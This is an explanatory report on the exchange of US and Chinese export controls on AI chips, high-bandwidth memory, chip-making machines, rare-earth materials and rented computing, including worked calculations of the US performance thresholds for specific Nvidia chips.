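# The US-China Exchange of Controls on AI Chips, Chip-Making Materials and Cloud Computing

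## Background: what AI computing depends on and who can restrict it

The United States and China each control goods that the other needs for artificial intelligence. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Since November 2026 it has also restricted renting such chips to Chinese firms in other countries. China restricts exports of materials needed to make chips, including gallium and the rare earths, a group of seventeen metals mostly refined in China. Both governments work mainly through export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a government licence to do so. Since 2022 each side has tightened, relaxed or paused its controls with the other's controls in mind.

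### What AI chips do

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. An AI chip has a layout suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, which is largely multiplying and adding big arrays of numbers. It performs thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor performs a few. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for computer graphics. The American company Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. That estimate excludes Google's own AI chips because Google rents them out rather than selling them.

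Developers need computing power, or "compute", first to train a model. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions improve. This occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia chips. According to an analysis cited by IAPS, about 40 percent of the growth in training runs came from using more chips, 27 percent from better chips and 33 percent from longer runs. A developer who cannot buy the best chips can therefore make up some of the loss with more chips or more time, though this takes more electricity and engineering.

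Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes compute. The model's numbers stay fixed while the chips calculate answers to users' requests. Each request needs far less computing than training does, but the total rises with the number of users and the amount of computing used for each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that developers can get more capability from the same model by sampling many answers or letting it reason for longer, which sometimes takes about as much computing as a small training run. A country short of chips thus has weaker AI services as well as fewer new models.

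Much of an AI laboratory's compute goes to experiments and other research. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which roughly 10 percent went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs accounted for about 12 and 23 percent, respectively. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins, but they suggest that a chip shortage limits how many ideas a laboratory can test as well as how large a model it can train. A company that learns from others which ideas worked can skip some of that testing.

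Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing power grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

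Compute is also the easiest of AI's three inputs for a government to stop at a border. The other two, data and algorithms, travel as files and in people's heads, whereas chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) urged the United States and its allies to preserve their advantage in making the most advanced AI chips, and the policy scholar Ben Buchanan similarly argued that compute gave the United States a uniquely durable advantage. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that officials favour compute as a target partly because it suits their usual work of writing numerical thresholds, licensing shipments and auditing facilities. This criticism is persuasive where officials treat a quantity of compute as a measure of what a model can do, but less so against the simpler claim that developers need a great many chips, which their spending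 supports.

### One chip from design to data centre

The H100, Nvidia's most advanced chip of 2024, went through companies in at least four countries before anyone could use it, and a government could have interrupted the process at almost every stage.

An Nvidia chip begins as a design in the United States. Nvidia's engineers specify what the chip should do, work out and simulate its circuits, and produce files that describe its physical layout, a process that takes a year or longer for a leading chip. They depend on specialised software, and most of its large suppliers, including Cadence, Synopsys and Ansys, are American, according to Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the US share of the market in chip design and design tools at 85 percent and China's at 5 percent. Nvidia's main American competitor is AMD. Huawei leads the Chinese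 designers, followed by firms such as Cambricon and Biren. At this stage the United States can withhold both the finished chips and the software a Chinese rival would use to design its own.

Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its chip designs to TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication capacity. TSMC builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away the material this leaves exposed. It then adds chemicals that change the silicon's electrical properties, polishes the surface and starts again. The whole process takes hundreds of steps. Taiwan could withhold this service. US rules already bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, because they also cover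 foreign factories that use American technology. Huawei instead uses SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that makes lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength can draw the finest patterns in a single exposure. Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, cannot buy them, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. SMIC therefore has to make fine patterns through repeated exposures on older machines, which takes longer and leaves more room for defects. The Dutch government announced its restrictions on ASML's exports in 2023 and later widened them, and observers see them as part of an American policy towards China, according to The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand*. The United States also has leverage of its own because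 American companies such as Applied Materials make much of the other equipment in a chip factory.

An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so designers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. TSMC makes the processor, but three other firms supply the HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of AI chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Chinese buyers stocked up before new American controls in effect closed the Chinese market. Samsung shipped them an estimated seven million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024.

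TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one package, on a thin silicon layer with dense wiring between them, using a method it calls CoWoS. Ordinary packaging cannot provide enough connections, so a company with good processors still needs CoWoS or an equivalent to make a competitive AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. Most of the remaining processor production goes into phones and computers, and AI companies can outbid the makers of those products for it. There was little HBM or CoWoS capacity left to bid for, which helps explain why controls on HBM hit China so hard.

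The finished chip goes onto a circuit board, then into a server in a data centre. Its owner and its user are often different firms. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. The user can also be in a different country from the chip, so a rule against shipping chips to China does not by itself prevent a Chinese company from renting one in Malaysia. The government of the country where the data centre stands can restrict such a rental, and so can the United States if it attaches conditions to the chips.

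China is mostly a buyer in this account, or the maker of a less advanced substitute, but it is strong in refining raw materials. It accounted for 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80 percent of natural graphite and 36 percent of mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported by The Straits Times in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It was also the leading producer and exporter of germanium. Part of the reason is industrial scale. Gallium, for instance, is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and China has by far the largest aluminium industry. These materials go into specialised semiconductors, satellites and military equipment, and chipmakers use some rare earths to polish wafers. The quantities are small and cost little compared with an H100, but a factory that runs out of one of these materials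 may have to stop.

### Two legal systems

American controls on these goods rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018. The act covers "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy take part in the decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The regulations include the Commerce Control List, which identifies items by their technical characteristics. Other provisions depend on who the buyer is. In September 2025, for example, BIS added Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. From then on, suppliers needed a licence to send the company anything the regulations cover.

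China's system is newer. It is based on the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), in force since 1 December 2020. The *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, put the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) in charge of dual-use goods. Much of the structure resembles the American one, with a list of controlled items, a list of foreign buyers whom exporters must avoid, and a duty to seek a licence even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows that they could endanger national security. With approval from higher authorities, MOFCOM can also control unlisted goods temporarily, for up to two years.

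The National People's Congress also authorised retaliation in Article 48, which allows countermeasures against any country that endangers China's security or interests "by abusing export control measures". Article 44 extends legal liability to organisations and individuals outside China. Chinese officials therefore had a legal basis for answering American controls with their own almost two years before the first major American measure on AI chips.

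Both governments can impose controls quickly. BIS may issue a rule without first publishing a draft for comment. It did so in November 2026, when it filed its rule on rented computing on the 16th and put it into force on the 19th (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### Bans, licences and the presumptions behind them

Most export controls are not bans, although news reports often describe them all that way. A ban rules out the export altogether, as when China prohibited shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024. Under a licence requirement, the exporter may ship once the government has agreed, so how much trade continues depends on how officials treat the applications.

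American regulations usually state in advance how officials will review licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, though they may still refuse it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to several conditions. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more willing to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore stops a good deal of trade by discouraging companies from applying. The change applied only to shipments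 from the United States. The presumption of denial remained for the same chips sent to China from a third country.

The Chinese law has no comparable default. Article 13 lists factors, including national security, the sensitivity of the item, the destination and the end user, and lets officials decide how to weigh them. MOFCOM has 45 working days to decide, but that limit excludes time spent on expert opinions or checks of the end user, and it does not apply to cases sent up to the State Council. The ministry can therefore slow exports considerably, or speed them up again, without changing its rules. Either government can also suspend a measure, which leaves it on the books to take effect again when the suspension ends.

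### From 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted Chinese purchases of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and it later widened the restrictions several times. China introduced licence requirements and bans on materials. In October 2025 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Busan, South Korea, on a truce that suspended some of both sides' measures. The new American rule on rented computing strained the truce in November 2026, and China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings. The ministry warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own minerals ban until 27 January 2027, The Straits Times reported.

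## US limits on chips by performance

A performance threshold is a number, calculated from a chip's specifications, at which an exporter begins to need a licence. BIS sets the thresholds for AI chips in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. They are practical because an exporter can check a chip against them using the maker's data sheet, without asking officials, and they apply regardless of the chip's name or designer. But a designer can do the same calculation in advance and make a chip that stays within the limits. BIS tightened the limits in 2023 and again in 2025, each time after Nvidia had built chips for China that complied with the rules then in force.

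### Processing power and links between chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first performance test in October 2022. The test covered only chips that met both a condition for processing power and a condition for the speed of their links to other chips.

To measure processing power, BIS multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Bit length is the count of binary digits in each number. A chip can often handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a count of operations alone would depend on which length the maker chose to quote. BIS later named the result total processing performance (TPP). In the wording of 2023 the formula is:

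TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The limit in October 2022 was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Exporters must use the highest speed the maker claims, and if results differ by bit length, the highest one counts. They leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which makers call sparsity.

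The second condition was a combined transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips, excluding memory. The chips in a training run keep exchanging partial results, and slow links leave the processors waiting.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at 600 GB/s, so it only just met both conditions. The newer H100 exceeded them by a wide margin. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the A800 and H800, which Nvidia then made for Chinese customers, as basically the same chips with slower links. Nvidia cut the links to 400 GB/s on both. On the H800 it also slowed 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs far more than AI does. The limit on links also covered any chip "programmable to have"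 the higher rate, so Nvidia could not just slow the links with software that a buyer might reverse.

The control covered only chips that met both conditions, so it did not apply to the H800, even though its processing power was more than three times the threshold. The H800's slower links were a drawback, but engineers can arrange a training run so that the chips exchange less data, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did when it trained its models on a few thousand H800s.

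### Performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links because it had learned that some chips outside the control offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From then on, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under the strictest control, and the A800 and H800 both exceeded that figure.

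A limit on TPP alone has an obvious gap, however. A buyer could purchase a larger number of smaller chips, each below the limit, and link them together. BIS therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area is measured in square millimetres. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would be the same because its area would also be a quarter of the original. Only the parts of a chip that process data count towards the area, and only if they are made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by attaching cheap silicon from an older process.

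BIS combined the two measures in two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip falls under the control if it fits any row. An exporter needed a licence to sell an upper-tier data-centre chip to China, and BIS would presume to deny it. An exporter of a lower-tier data-centre chip could instead notify BIS, which had 25 days to review the sale and could refuse this route. A data-centre chip is outside both tiers if its TPP is below 1,600. Between 1,600 and 2,400 it is outside only if its density is below 3.2, and between 2,400 and 4,800 only if its density is below 1.6.

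Chips for gaming and other consumer uses are treated separately. The entry does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. For consumer chips at or above that level, exporters could use the notification procedure. BIS wanted to avoid bringing consumer products under the control as they improved, but the exemption makes a chip's status depend partly on how its maker advertises it.

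### The calculation for five chips

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is half of that, 989.5 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, and dividing by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. The same steps, using the published or reported specifications of the other chips, produce this table:

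| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | controlled | controlled |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | not controlled | controlled |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | controlled | controlled |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | not controlled | controlled |
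| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | not controlled | not controlled |

The H20 was Nvidia's main product for China after the 2023 change. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more is controlled if its density is at least 1.6, but below 2,400 the density limit is 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Nvidia lowered the density by using the same large die as the H100 with only about 15 percent of the processing power. Because BIS no longer considered the speed of links between chips, Nvidia could keep them as fast as the H100's.

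Nvidia's two smaller chips for the Chinese market were in effect designed around two other limits in the same table. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of about 3.1, just under the limit of 3.2. The L2 is much denser, at about 5.2, but its TPP of about 1,540 is below 1,600, where the density limits start to apply.

Several cut-offs are in force, so how far a chip exceeds "the limit" depends on which one is used. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight controls, puts the H100 and the later H200, which has the same processing power and better memory, at almost ten times the threshold. That is right for the lowest cut-off, 1,600, but the chips are only 3.3 times the 4,800 cut-off.

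### Why memory became the issue

Neither test included the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and BIS had expressly excluded memory traffic from the 2022 link condition. Memory speed can be the most important measure for running a trained model.

A language model writes its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory and do arithmetic with them. If a model of 70 billion one-byte numbers serves a single user on one chip, the H20, which can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second, needs about 17 milliseconds to read the model once. The arithmetic, roughly 140 billion operations, takes it about half a millisecond. The H100 does the arithmetic almost seven times faster but reads only 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it needs about 21 milliseconds for each reading. In this simplified case the H20 is faster despite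 its weaker processor, because reading memory takes most of the time.

The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it reads the model once for all of them and spends more of its time on arithmetic. Reading a long question also depends mainly on processing power, since the chip can work on all the question's tokens together. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, a newsletter article, gives the H20 a 20 percent higher peak output of tokens than the H100 and 25 percent less delay between tokens when it handles few requests at a time. The H100 remained much better for training.

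*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) searched more widely through possible designs that would comply with the American limits. Its optimised designs were 4 percent faster than a restricted chip at processing the question and 27 percent faster at generating the answer. The designs existed only on paper, but they suggest that the limits left room for chips besides the H20 to generate answers faster than a restricted chip.

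In December 2024 BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory sold by itself, based on its bandwidth per square millimetre. The control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could not freely buy the most advanced memory stacks but could buy an H20 with such stacks attached.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered in any of these places. Nvidia reported in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". BIS had stopped counting interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that the new requirement also applied to AMD's MI308.

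The requirement covered chips based on their memory bandwidth, but the government's stated reason for it was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. Since 2022 BIS had required a licence for many chips, including some far below the 3A090 limits, if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 thousand trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 thousand trillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. *The H20 Problem*, which the Institute for Progress published shortly before Nvidia disclosed the requirement, calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach this level. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered some 1.3 million, so they would have had to spread them over about 500 data centres to stay below it. This did not prove a violation, but it strongly suggested that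 buyers would use H20s in supercomputers, because splitting up the chips would make them much less useful for training.

The government imposed the requirement through a direct notice to Nvidia, leaving the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged. The notice took effect at once and required a licence for every sale, where previously the need for one had depended on a judgement about the buyer's plans. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use (Nvidia, 2025). Designing a chip to fall just below a threshold therefore carries a considerable financial risk, because the government can still restrict its sale.

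### Designing below the line, and chips that outgrow it

Manufacturers can design chips to fit any published limit, and the A800, H800 and H20 show how quickly a capable one can do so. The limits still had some effect, since each redesign gave up something, and the H20's processing power was a small fraction of the H100's. But designers will naturally cut whatever the formula measures and keep or improve everything else. A limit therefore achieves less when a chip's useful performance depends more on things the formula does not measure.

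A fixed performance limit also becomes outdated as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, a pace that would make the best chip about eleven times as fast in five years. This is partly an advantage for a government that wants to hold a rival back, since the permitted chips fall further behind each year without any new rule. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best chip, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. The difference per dollar was much smaller, at 5.2 times, and the B300's memory bandwidth is only about twice the H20's. TPP, the measure BIS chose, can therefore overstate the disadvantage for a company that mainly wants to run models cheaply.

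As the gap between the US thresholds and the most advanced chips widens, chipmakers have less reason to design chips that stay under the thresholds. Nvidia's proposed successor for China, the B30A, would have exceeded them by more than 18 times, according to the Institute for Progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that Nvidia could sell such a chip only with the government's permission, which President Trump declined to give.

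The performance density limit worked well against one workaround. It made small, dense chips unattractive as substitutes and forced Nvidia to use a full-sized die for each H20, which raises the cost per unit of processing power. But it did not limit memory. The Institute for Progress proposed two ways to fill that gap. BIS could control any data-centre chip packaged with memory that is already controlled when sold separately, which would reuse existing definitions. Or it could add memory bandwidth as a third measure beside TPP and density, with an easily updated threshold. The second option seems better suited to a field in which the important measure has already changed once.

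Ning and Wentzlaff would also base the limits on features of a chip's internal design. When they combined such features with the existing measures, the spread in real-task performance among chips with similar scores was up to 42 times narrower than with theoretical processing power alone. Their approach could also replace the marketing test for consumer chips, because a chip's design can suit games while making it inherently poor at AI. The rule would be more complicated, however, and exporters had already complained to BIS that the 2022 version was too hard to understand.

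Periodic revision is the simplest response and the one BIS has used most, but it is slow. The Institute for Progress notes that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, and that plans for the memory controls leaked almost six months before they took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. The April 2025 notice addressed part of this problem by covering future chips that match the H20. But its phrase "combination thereof" gives no formula, so a designer cannot calculate whether a new chip with somewhat less memory bandwidth and somewhat faster links would need a licence.

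BIS set numerical limits again in January 2026, when it opened case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, according to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, falls just under both limits, so this time the thresholds seem to have been set around existing products. Memory bandwidth is now a written criterion, but only for how officials review an application. BIS also uses TPP in its November 2026 rule on rented computing, which adds up the TPP of all the chips made available to Chinese customers and sets the threshold at 12 million.

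## Rules that reach into other countries

Performance limits would achieve little if they applied only to goods leaving the United States. A Chinese designer could send its files to TSMC in Taiwan and receive the finished chips without anything crossing an American border. The United States tries to prevent this with extraterritorial controls, which restrict trade between two other countries in goods that contain the controlling state's technology or material, or that were made using its technology.

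One kind of extraterritorial control depends on a product's American content. Under the US "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made product bound for China generally becomes subject to US export regulations only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. During Donald Trump's first term, ASML planned to ship an EUV lithography machine to a Chinese customer. The machine's American content was below the limit then in force, so the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, had to ask the Dutch prime minister to stop the sale. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X, reports that American officials shared an intelligence assessment, the Dutch licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine.

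A chip made in Taiwan has even less American content, so for chips the United States relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a company made a product.

### The foreign direct product rule applied to one chip

Suppose a designer in Shanghai orders an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 from TSMC, which will make it in Taiwan and send it to Shanghai. To find out whether it needs an American licence, TSMC has to consider the factory, the chip, the destination and the buyer.

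BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* define a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or software. The rules also cover anything made in a foreign plant if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One American-designed etching or inspection machine on the production line is therefore enough, even if it was built outside the United States, and every advanced chip factory has such machines.

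The chip must also be of a controlled type. The version of the rule for advanced computing covers chips that meet the limits in entry 3A090. This chip's TPP of 6,000 is above the 4,800 cut-off.

At first the destination also decided whether the regulations applied. Under the October 2022 wording, they applied only if the exporter knew that the chip was going to China or Macau, or into a computer or other equipment bound for either. BIS added other countries of concern in October 2023 and has since extended this version of the rule to the whole world. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule kept that scope in November 2026. The regulations now apply to the same chip if TSMC sends it to Germany, and still apply after someone builds it into a server.

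Whether a chip subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on its classification, destination, buyer and intended use. A data-centre chip this powerful needs one for China, and because it would ship from Taiwan, BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. TSMC would therefore need Washington's permission to send a Taiwanese product to Shanghai, and would probably not get it. TSMC could not protect itself by asking no questions, because "knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS does not control Taiwan's ports, but TSMC depends on American machines, software and spare parts and would risk losing access to them if it ignored the rule.

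### Listed buyers and their subsidiaries

BIS can use the Entity List to restrict chips that the advanced computing version of the rule does not cover, such as ordinary phone processors. In 2020 it added a footnote to Huawei's entry that applies a separate version of the direct product rule. This version covers chips of any performance, even unfinished wafers, if the factory used the specified American technology and Huawei is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user. It also covers parts for equipment that Huawei makes or orders.

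BIS introduced another footnote in 2022 for Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing or weapons of mass destruction, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. In October 2023 it applied this footnote to the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a licence to supply these organisations or anyone acting for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

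A listed company can get around a list of names by buying through a firm with a different name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* compares the regulators' pursuit of such front companies to whack-a-mole. In September 2025 BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed organisations to any company in which they owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed company held 30 percent of a trading firm and another held 25 percent, the rule covered the firm. Exporters therefore had to check who owned their customers as well as whether the customers were listed, which is much harder where ownership records are poor. BIS suspended the rule under the truce of October 2025.

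### Foundries and the designers behind their orders

A foundry sees a chip's layout but relies on the customer, which may be a shell company, for much of what it knows about the chip's purpose. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) placed the burden of proof on the foundry and its customer. BIS would presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, was a data-centre chip in the upper tier of 3A090.

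ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three ways to overcome this presumption. First, BIS could have approved the designer, or the designer could count as authorised. Second, the foundry could package the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attest that the chip was not powerful enough to be covered. Third, an approved packaging company could attest that the chip was not powerful enough. Authorised designers had to be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China, and send the foundry information for BIS about their end users. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that since April 2026 they have also had to apply for approval, and that their authorised status lasts 180 days.

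In November 2026 BIS withdrew the two attestation routes for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, a range of other countries of concern, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It also began to require a licence for upper-tier chips, whatever their destination, if their designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A foundry may thus need American permission to send a chip to Germany because of who designed it.

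The stricter rule affects companies with no Chinese connection. Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised designers, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). In South Korea, the newspaper ETNews reported concern for Samsung's foundry and for local packaging companies, which had used the attestation route to process foreign designers' orders quickly (이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). BIS tightened the rule to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries.

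### China's 0.1 percent rule

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM announced China's first extraterritorial export control. The ministry based the control on Article 49 of the 2024 regulation on dual-use goods, which it had not used before, according to Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* (2025). Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign companies would need a Chinese permit to send certain goods from one foreign country to another.

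The notice covered some permanent magnets and sputtering targets, along with parts and modules containing them. A sputtering target is a piece of metal that a machine knocks atoms off to lay a thin film on a wafer. Magnets drive motors in many machines, including those that move wafers with great precision. A foreign-made item on the list needed a permit if certain Chinese rare earths, such as dysprosium, terbium or yttrium, made up 0.1 percent or more of its value. A $2,000 motor module would reach this limit with $2 of dysprosium. A $100 million lithography machine would need $100,000 of the listed metals, so the rule would more easily cover the machine's spare motors than the machine itself.

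Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of three American rules in the notice. The 0.1 percent test is a de minimis rule. Another clause is a direct product rule, which covers listed goods made abroad with Chinese technology for processing rare earths or making magnets. The third resembles the Affiliates Rule, since MOFCOM planned to refuse permits, in principle, for listed buyers and subsidiaries in which they held 50 percent or more.

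MOFCOM would decide case by case on goods for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and memory chips with at least 256 layers. It would do the same for the equipment and materials used to make those chips, and for research on AI with potential military uses. The boundary for logic chips is close to the one in the American foundry rule, but the AI clause is much vaguer than any American performance limit because it sets no numerical threshold. Case-by-case review is more lenient on paper than the American presumption of denial, but it would have given Chinese officials discretion over supplies to almost every leading chipmaker.

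The Chinese rule's content limit is 250 times lower than the usual American one for goods going to China. The rule applied to shipments to any place outside mainland China, whereas American licence requirements depend more on the destination, the buyer and the chip's performance. The two governments also rely on different strengths, the United States on machines and know-how and China on rare earths. A factory can identify American technology from its own equipment, but a company that buys a finished magnet cannot easily tell where its dysprosium came from. MOFCOM therefore required each seller to declare to the next buyer what share of the product's value came from Chinese rare earths.

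A ministry spokesperson described the range of controlled items as limited and promised easier licensing, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025). Foreign companies could send goods for medical emergencies and disaster relief without a permit if they notified MOFCOM within ten working days. The list of materials was short, but the clause on parts and modules would have applied to many manufacturers that never buy rare earths directly. The permit requirement for foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025 but never took effect, because MOFCOM suspended the notice under the truce.

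### Chip-making machines and the allies

Extraterritorial controls are hardest to apply to chip-making machines because several of the most important manufacturers are in allied countries with their own export controls. ASML of the Netherlands makes most of the world's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which use longer-wavelength light than EUV machines. The most capable DUV machines are immersion machines, which have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. In Japan, Nikon and Canon also make lithography equipment, and Tokyo Electron makes other chip-making machines.

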